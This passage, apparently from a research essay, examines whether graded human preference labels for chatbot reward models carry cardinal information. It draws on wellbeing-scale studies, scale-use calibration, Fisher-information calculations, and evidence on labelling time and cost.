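The voucher result holds whatever increasing numbers we assign to the three answers. In the voucher group, 82.6% of people said they were at least "pretty happy" and 26.2% said "very happy", compared with 71.2% and 24.2% in the control group. Because the voucher group is ahead at both cut-offs, its average is always higher. Bond and Lang can reverse the result only by assuming that the control group's "very happy" people are much happier than the voucher group's. In a 2016 draft, they defend this assumption by arguing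 that the shares are evidence of different spreads of happiness in the two groups. But that inference depends on the assumed shape of the distribution, which we can't confirm from the three answers.

Kaiser and Vendrik studied both relabelling and Bond and Lang's method, and found reversals impossible or implausible for almost all variables of interest. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, tried to measure what counts as plausible. They score a scale's unevenness as the standard deviation of its step sizes divided by its largest possible value. The score ranges from 0, when all steps are equal, to 1, when one step covers the whole range.

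Researchers asked 1,127 people in the United States and Britain to rate their life satisfaction from 0 to 10, then use sliders to show how far apart they considered the numbers. The average unevenness score was between 0.15 and 0.20, depending on the adjustments for inattention and effort. About 36% of those who passed the checks spaced the numbers equally, and hardly anyone scored above 0.5. A method that relies less on introspection, in which people rated their own height from 0 to 10 and then reported it in ordinary units, gave a similar score of 0.14.

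A score of 0.17 allows quite large differences in step size, although Kaiser and Lepinteur call it mild. With that score, five of the ten steps on an 11-point scale could be three times as large as the other five.

They then recalculated 28,522 estimates from 73 economics papers on wellbeing. Stretching the answer scale in some way could reverse the sign of about 60% of them, but only 25% if the stretch's score had to stay within the average range. Most of these estimates were for control variables that the papers never printed. Plausible stretching reversed almost none of the main results that were statistically significant at the 5% level.

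The sizes of effects held up much less well. In a survey of 1.2 million Americans, if the steps on the scale were equal, someone on the median income would need about $226,000 more a year to make up for being unemployed. With a score of 0.2, the figure could be anywhere from $186,000 to $312,000. Across the papers that included both unemployment and income, the average ratio of their effects varied between 2 and 5 under plausible stretching.

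This result is much better for happiness researchers than for developers who want to measure preference strength. Researchers often need only the sign of an effect, such as whether unemployment makes people less satisfied. A developer who trains on grades needs to know how much worse a dangerous dose is than a spelling slip, and uneven steps between grades distort that ratio.

### Checking ratings against behaviour and response times

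If ratings carry real information about feelings, they should predict what people do. Kaiser and Oswald (2022) tested this in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, using about 700,000 observations from Britain, Germany and Australia. They used people's satisfaction with their home, partner, job or health to predict who would move house, separate, change jobs or go into hospital within the next year.

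In 9 of 12 cases, a single rating predicted the outcome better than a set of economic and social variables that included income, education and marital status, though most of the margins were small. For moving house in Germany, the model using the rating explained 9.1% of the variation, and the model using the other variables explained 8.9%. The chance of leaving fell in a nearly straight line as satisfaction rose, and allowing for a curve improved the predictions only a little.

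That is good evidence that the numbers aren't meaningless, but weaker evidence that the steps are equal. The line could still be straight if the step from 2 to 3 stood for a larger gain in satisfaction than the step from 8 to 9, but each unit of satisfaction mattered less to unhappy people's decisions, by enough to offset this. Bond and Lang similarly note that test scores predict wages even though they are ordinal. Kaiser and Oswald's main models also compare each person with their own average, so they can't show whether one person's seven equals another's.

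Response times can help reveal differences in happiness that surveys with few answer categories hide. In *Happy Times*, Liu and Netzer (2023) reason that someone far above the threshold for "happy" should choose that answer faster than someone just above it. The drift-diffusion model similarly predicts that raters choose faster between two outputs when their preference is stronger. If the "very happy" people in the voucher experiment's control group really were much happier, they should have answered faster.

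Liu and Netzer surveyed about 8,000 people online. Anyone who answered "rather happy" then had to choose between "very happy" and "moderately happy". Those who chose "very happy" had answered the first question faster on average. The same pattern appeared for both extreme answers to all seven questions, in two versions of the survey. Of the 28 comparisons, 25 were significant at the 1% level.

They also prove that one group is happier on average than another if, at every cut-off time, a larger share of its members have answered "happy" and a smaller share have answered "unhappy". This assumes that response speed depends on distance from the threshold in the same way for everyone. With two possible answers, the test could rank every pair of groups they compared on satisfaction with work and social life, but only some pairs on overall happiness. With three answers it could rank none, because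 a slow "neither" could come from someone near either threshold. The usual assumptions therefore seem sound for some questions and doubtful for others.

In the Happier Lives Institute's *The Comparability of Subjective Scales*, the philosopher Michael Plant defends treating happiness scores as cardinal. He sets out four conditions: people must experience feelings in units, report them in equal steps, keep the same scale over time, and use the same scale as each other. A summary of the paper likens failures of the last three to measuring sticks that are bent, change length or differ between people. Plant needs the conditions to hold only roughly, since a slightly bent stick is still useful. *A Happy Probability* (2024) likewise treats how close the scores come to a cardinal scale as the important question.

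Plant also suggests why people might use a scale in the same way, an explanation he calls the Grice–Schelling hypothesis. Survey respondents want the reader to understand them, so they choose the interpretation they expect others to choose, and equal steps between fixed ends are an obvious choice. The slider results partly support this, though most people didn't say they wanted equal steps. The argument seems weaker for chatbot raters' grades, because "much better" has no natural upper end for raters to converge on.

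### Correcting for how each person uses the scale

Wherever the data had at least four possible answers, Bond and Lang tested whether different groups use the same thresholds, and they rejected that hypothesis every time. Disabled people, for example, seemed to have lower standards for reporting high satisfaction, which would make them look better adapted to their disability than they are. Barrington-Leigh (2024) describes people who use only a few round values on the scale. This habit is related to education, so it distorts estimates of how education affects satisfaction.

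In 2004 Gary King and colleagues proposed a correction that uses anchoring vignettes, short descriptions of imaginary people whose lives everyone rates. Suppose two respondents both rate their own lives at 7, but one rates the life of a man with a steady job and a bad back at 5 and the other rates it at 8. Their sevens mean different things, because the first considers their own life better than the man's and the second considers theirs worse.

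The method assumes that people judge the imaginary man by the standard they apply to themselves, and that they all picture the same life for him. The economist Angus Deaton doubts the second assumption. People may fill in missing details from their own lives, or be unable to imagine a situation very different from theirs.

Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, reduce this problem by adding questions that have nothing to do with wellbeing, such as how dark a grey circle is. Everyone sees the same circle, so consistent differences between people's answers should reflect how they use the scale. On a scale from 0 to 100, they model a person's answer, apart from random error, as

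$$r = 60 + \alpha + \beta\,(w-60)$$

where w is what the average person would answer about the same thing. The shifter α measures how generous a person's answers are in general. The stretcher β measures how much of the scale they use. The 60 is the estimated point around which people's scales expand and contract.

For example, suppose the average person rates one circle at 40 and another at 80. Two respondents rate the same circles and their own lives:

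| | Lighter circle | Darker circle | Shifter α | Stretcher β | Own life | Own life, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First respondent | 38 | 98 | 8 | 1.5 | 83 | 70 |
| Second respondent | 41 | 69 | −5 | 0.7 | 62 | 70 |

The first respondent rates the circles 60 points apart, while the average person rates them 40 apart, so β is 60/40, or 1.5. Solving the equation for w then gives 70 for both the 83 and the 62, which removes the apparent 21-point gap.

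Single answers are too noisy to correct each person's ratings separately. Benjamin and colleagues asked 3,358 people 18 calibration questions, half visual and half vignettes. They estimate that 95% of true stretchers, which measure how widely people spread their answers across the scale, lie between 0.4 and 1.6, but the typical standard error for one person was 0.27. They therefore corrected group statistics, such as averages and variances. Allowing for scale use and random error cut the variance of reported wellbeing by more than half. It barely changed how life satisfaction was related to age, income and other characteristics, but it changed several of the results for anxiety.

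The correction also made people's ratings of their own height match their height in ordinary units more closely, which suggests it measures something real. When people answered again around seven weeks later, about 90% of the variation in stretchers persisted, compared with about half for shifters.

The method still works only if people use the scale for circles the way they use it for their lives. Only about three fifths of the variation in scale use was shared across different kinds of question. People who spread out their ratings of the visual items were only slightly more likely to spread out their wellbeing ratings (a correlation of 0.12). The correlation was 0.46 for vignettes, although some of that may come from people reading their own lives into them. The corrected number is also only what the average person would report. It doesn't address Robbins's objection that two people in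 the same situation may feel different amounts of satisfaction.

### Calibrating raters of chatbot outputs

None of these studies involved raters of chatbot outputs, so what follows is inference. If raters score outputs one at a time, subtracting one of a rater's scores from another cancels the shifter but leaves the stretcher. Suppose the two respondents above score outputs that the average rater would put at 70 and 50. The first gives them 83 and 53, a difference of 30. The second gives them 62 and 48, a difference of 14. The first rater's preference looks more than twice as strong as the second's, although both see the same difference in quality.

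Grades given directly to a pair have the same weakness. A generous rater has no separate score to inflate, but one who tends to extremes will choose "significantly better" where another chooses "slightly better". Under Llama 2's larger margins, the required gap would then be 3 instead of 1. If the developer assigns pairs to raters at random, these differences mostly add noise, because a reward model averages over similar pairs. They cause bias when different raters judge different subjects.

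Developers could have every rater grade the same calibration pairs to measure each rater's stretcher, which is how widely they spread their grades for the same differences in strength. This should work better than dividing a rater's values by their standard deviation, as Whitfill and Slocum did for CardinalPrefs, because dividing also shrinks real differences in strength between raters.

Choosing the pairs would be harder than choosing grey circles. Raters may grade the joke about religion differently because their values differ, and the developer shouldn't remove that difference. A pair with a wrong dose would work better, provided the instructions point out the error so that every rater notices it. But a nurse may still grade the error more severely because she cares more about safety, and the correction would then wrongly weaken all her other grades. Asking how much longer one answer is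 than another would avoid that problem, but might reveal little about how a rater grades quality.

The number of pairs each rater labels also matters. CardinalPrefs had only five raters, so giving each of them 100 calibration pairs would add about 2% to the work. If those judgments were as noisy as the survey answers, the error in each stretcher would fall from 0.27 to about 0.11. At three labels per pair, HelpSteer3's raters gave only about 19 labels each on average, barely more than the 18 calibration questions that left an error of 0.27 in the survey.

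For a dataset like HelpSteer3, calibrating groups of raters would be more realistic. If a few hundred raters from Scale AI and a few hundred from Translated graded the same English pairs, the average grades would be precise enough to tell whether Scale AI's raters really grade more strongly.

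## What a graded label costs and how much information it adds

A developer who can pay for one more hour of rating could use it to collect grades or more plain choices. Grades take longer, so the hour yields fewer of them. They are worth collecting only if each one adds enough information about the reward gap to make up for the smaller number.

### How much one label tells

Fisher information measures how sharply the probabilities of the possible labels change as the gap Δ changes. If each label carries information I, then n labels on one pair estimate its gap with a standard error of about 1/√(nI). Under the ordered logit model, which researchers fitted to HelpSteer's grades, and with known thresholds,

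$$I = \frac{1-\sum_k p_k^3}{3}$$

where pₖ is the probability of grade k. To derive this, let Fₖ be the probability of grade k or lower. A small rise in Δ changes log pₖ at a rate of Fₖ + Fₖ₋₁ − 1. The information is the average of the square of that rate, and the sum simplifies to the formula above. For a plain choice it reduces to p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25.

Suppose there are seven grades, all equally likely when the outputs are equally good. At a gap of zero, each has a probability of 1/7 and the information is (1 − 7/343)/3, or 0.327. That is 31% more than a plain choice gives, so grades pay only if they take less than about 31% longer. With the same thresholds, the break-even point rises quickly as the gap grows:

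| Gap Δ | Information, plain choice | Information, seven grades | Extra time at which grades break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.327 | 31% |
| 1 | 0.197 | 0.318 | 62% |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.274 | 161% |
| 3 | 0.045 | 0.181 | 300% |

At a gap of 3, 95% of plain choices favour the same output, so the developer learns very little from one more. Graded labels still vary, with 77% in the top grade and 12% in the next.

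For close pairs, a few grades give nearly as much information as many. With equally likely grades and a gap of zero, the information is 0.250 for two grades (win and loss), 0.296 for three (win, tie and loss), 0.320 for five and 0.333 for infinitely many. Adding only a tie option therefore provides more than half of the possible gain.

Medical researchers face the same choice when they measure a trial's outcome on an ordered scale. *Statistical analyses of ordinal outcomes in randomised controlled trials* cites a finding that reducing such a scale to two categories raises the variance of the estimated odds ratio by 25–50%. The 31% for seven grades falls within that range.

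### What changes the calculation

The formula assumes that the noise is logistic, that its spread and the thresholds are the same for every rater and pair, and that the developer knows the thresholds. If the developer has to estimate the thresholds, doing so uses some of the information.

Grades add less information when raters use them inconsistently, especially when the gap is large. Suppose that raters pick a side (or a tie) as the model predicts, but half the time choose at random among the three grades on that side. Even if the developer allows for this, grades add only 17% more information at a gap of zero, down from 31%, and give 1.7 times the information at a gap of 3, down from 4 times. The retest on ChatGPT answers measured only direction, so it doesn't show how common such random grading is.

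Extra plain choices can cover new prompts and outputs, which helps a reward model generalise. A formula for a single pair leaves out this benefit. With enough judgments per pair, however, grades can separate the spelling slip from the dangerous medical advice, which no number of plain choices can do.

### Theories for and against grades

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) gave an early theoretical argument for graded labels in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*. They turn each label into a number between 0 and 1, with 0.5 for a tie, and train the reward model on these numbers with the soft-label loss. They require only that the labels for a pair average out to the share of the population that prefers the first output. If that share is 80%, raters could call the first output better 60% of the time and call the pair a tie 40% of the time, since 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.

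They prove that, under this condition, grades never give a higher Rademacher complexity than plain choices. Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of models can fit random noise. A lower value gives a tighter limit on how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data. The theorem doesn't establish whether accuracy improves, or by how much.

The condition also fails for the spelling slip, because "slightly better" counts as 0.75 but about 99% of people prefer the correct spelling. Liu, Pan and colleagues suggest telling raters that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer that output. Raters would then be predicting how many people agree with them instead of reporting how strongly they prefer the output.

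Their experiments used no human raters. A reward model with 27 billion parameters supplied a probability for each pair, and they sampled labels that met the condition exactly. They then trained two small models and tested them on RewardBench:

| Training labels | Accuracy, Llama (1 billion parameters) | Accuracy, Gemma (2 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain choices | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three grades | 80.2% | 85.8% |
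| Five grades | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probabilities | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the gain came from adding a tie, which is consistent with the information formula. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the differences were less than a point. The comparison also gave each method the same number of labels, so it didn't account for any extra time that grading takes.

A second experiment kept the number of labels at 32,768 and made 25%, 50% or 75% of them ties. Accuracy on held-out pairs rose by up to 1.2 points for Llama and 1.7 for Gemma, but RewardBench scores showed no steady trend. Training only on ties failed, because a model can fit them perfectly by giving every output the same score.

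Xu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *When Less Is More*, argue that discarding grades can make rankings more accurate. They compare two ways of ranking items: summing their grades and counting their wins. For one of their simulated settings, with four grades on each side, their formula implies that summing grades takes about 22% more comparisons than counting wins to rank two close items equally reliably.

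However, their model assumes that once a rater has picked a side, the grade doesn't depend on the size of the gap. The grade then adds only noise to the choice of side, so discarding it is bound to help. By contrast, under the ordered logit model with seven equally likely grades, summing the grades captures the full 31% gain for close pairs.

The Llama 2 results are evidence against this assumption, since even the reward model trained without the grades was much more accurate on pairs with stronger grades. The theorem is still a reason for caution when summing grades from raters who choose them almost at random.

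### How long labels take

No published study appears to have timed both graded and plain comparisons of chatbot outputs. The closest evidence is from *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025). Raters took 419 seconds to choose between two long responses, and 455 seconds (9% longer) when they also marked passages in them. Whitfill and Slocum report that stating a money value took a similar 6–10% extra time, but their figure is based only on raters' impressions.

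Picking a grade is presumably quicker than marking passages, so asking for one probably lengthens the task by much less than 31% when the outputs are long. This is less certain when the outputs are short. If picking a grade takes 5 seconds, it adds about 1% to a 419-second task but 50% to a 10-second one. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 people took about 57 seconds on average to judge a conversation, so 5 more seconds would add 9%.

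Suppose a plain choice takes a minute and a grade takes 10% longer. In an hour, a rater can make 60 plain choices or give about 54 grades. For evenly matched outputs, the total information is 15 from plain choices and 18 from grades. At a gap of 3, the totals are 2.7 from plain choices and 9.8 from grades. If grades took 50% longer, plain choices would give more information for evenly matched outputs (15 against 13), but grades would still give far more at a gap of 3.

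Scoring outputs one at a time is a different task from comparing them, and the evidence on its speed is mixed. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, gave workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk seven tasks, such as judging ages from photographs and rating advertising slogans. Workers took between 36% and 126% longer to give numeric scores than to make comparisons. Comparisons derived from the scores had more errors than direct comparisons in six of the seven tasks, so a score can't be treated as a comparison with extra detail.

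Later studies found different ratios:

- In *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026), people took 27.3 seconds to rate a painting and 10.7 seconds to make a comparison.
- In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight people showed no significant difference in speed, probably because comparisons required reading twice as many captions.
- In *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), people watching videos of simulated robots gave 14.0 ratings a minute but only 8.7 preferences.

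People in the robot study watched two videos for each preference, so they got through 17.4 videos a minute when comparing and 14.0 when rating. Comparisons lose their speed advantage when people spend most of the time reading or watching the second item, as they would with a long chatbot response.

### What labels cost

Published prices for human comparisons vary more than tenfold. *Skywork-Reward-V2* gives $0.10 to $0.70 per pair. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) estimates $1.30 to $1.55 by dividing the reported labour cost of an earlier dataset by its number of samples. *HRLAIF* (2024) gives ¥6.3 per pair for three raters, or ¥2.1 per judgment. None lists a separate price for grades. If developers pay by the hour and grading makes a label take 10% longer, each label costs 1 to 16 cents more at the dollar prices above.

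*Human or Synthetic?* says in the same estimate that a pair both written and labeled by language models costs 1 to 2 cents, so a developer could buy roughly 70 to 150 synthetic pairs for the price of one human comparison. Whether human raters grade their preferences or only pick the better output therefore has little effect on the budget, unless human judgments contain something synthetic ones lack.

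### Other ways to spend the hour

Recent studies compare some kinds of feedback on a fixed budget, but apparently none compares graded with plain comparisons by human raters. In *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, Goldberger and Rudi (2026) allow ratings and comparisons to differ in accuracy and cost. Their method repeatedly chooses whichever judgment should reduce the expected error most per unit of cost. The ratings are only thumbs up or thumbs down. In simulations, they worked best early on, for finding the good items, and comparisons then ranked those items.

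A measure of the information in ratings can overstate how much they help anyone choose between items, because it also counts information about how good the items are on average. *Covariate-dependent Joint Modeling of Multivariate Ordinal Preferences* (2026) proves that reducing ratings to a ranking always loses Fisher information, even if the ranking keeps ties. Some of that lost information could be about the items' average quality, which cancels out of every reward gap.

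A developer could also get more from plain comparisons by changing the interface or the choice of pairs. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), experts judging simulated robots gave 86.7% more preferences in the same time when they used an interface for comparing groups. Their error rate was 10.8%, against 12.8% for ordinary pairs, but the sample was too small to establish a difference. The increase in preferences is larger than the 31% increase in information from grading close pairs, although preferences from the same group may give overlapping information.

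*Reviving The Classics* (2025) uses Fisher information to choose which pairs to label, favouring varied outputs that aren't too easy to tell apart. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) found that choosing pairs for their expected information worked better than random sampling when the labelling budget was small. Grades have the smallest advantage over plain choices on close pairs, so they add less if a developer mostly labels such pairs.

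*Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026) found that, given which output a HelpSteer3 rater preferred, the rater's grade added only a little information about which output the majority preferred. This is a reason to doubt the value of grades if the developer only needs to know which output raters prefer. It is little evidence about their value for measuring the strength of a preference, because the study used grades to predict the majority's choice, and the rater's own vote was counted in that majority.

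The same survey found that raters' written reasons contained 0.89 bits of information about the strength they had chosen. If the three strengths were equally common, the maximum would be 1.58 bits, so raters did not choose strengths arbitrarily. But they may have just repeated the grade in words, for example by writing that one response was "slightly better".

### The methods side by side

| Method | What the developer observes | What the developer must assume | Extra time | Largest test with real raters | Main failure |
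|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ties | Win, loss or tie | A tie means a small difference, with one threshold for all pairs | Not measured | About 1.37 million arena votes | Raters who can't tell also call ties |
| Grades with fixed margins | A choice and its grade | The developer's margins match the real differences | Not measured | Over 1.4 million Llama 2 comparisons | Accuracy rose by half a point, and Meta later dropped the margin |
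| Grades with learned thresholds | A choice and its grade | All raters share thresholds, and noise has one spread | Not measured | 40,476 HelpSteer3 pairs | No consistent gain over other ways of using grades |
| Money values | A stated amount | A dollar is always worth the same | 6–10%, by raters' impression | Over 25,000 pairs, five raters | Amounts may not grow with the stakes |
| Quadratic votes | Votes bought from a fixed budget | Raters spend points in the best way, and each vote has equal influence | About 30% over a Likert scale | 3,551 survey respondents across three formats, none judging outputs | Votes from different batches aren't comparable |
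| Response times | A choice and how long it took | Speed reflects strength, not reading time or caution | None | MultiPref, with 227 raters | Logged times did no better than random order |

The tests in the table measure different things: how well a model of ties fits (the arena votes), how accurate a reward model is (the Llama 2 comparisons), and whether votes predict behaviour (the survey). A method tested with more raters is therefore not necessarily better supported.

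All six methods need a unit that stays the same from pair to pair, whether it is a threshold, a margin, a dollar, a point or a boundary on accumulated evidence. If raters need a larger difference to say "much better" about medicine than about spelling, learned thresholds will understate the medical error, and so will a cautious rater's response times.

The methods differ most in how they determine the size of a preference. Developers set margins themselves, so collecting more labels can't correct a bad choice. Thresholds can be learned from the labels, but this requires an assumption about noise. Raters give money values and quadratic votes directly, so a developer could check either with a scope test.
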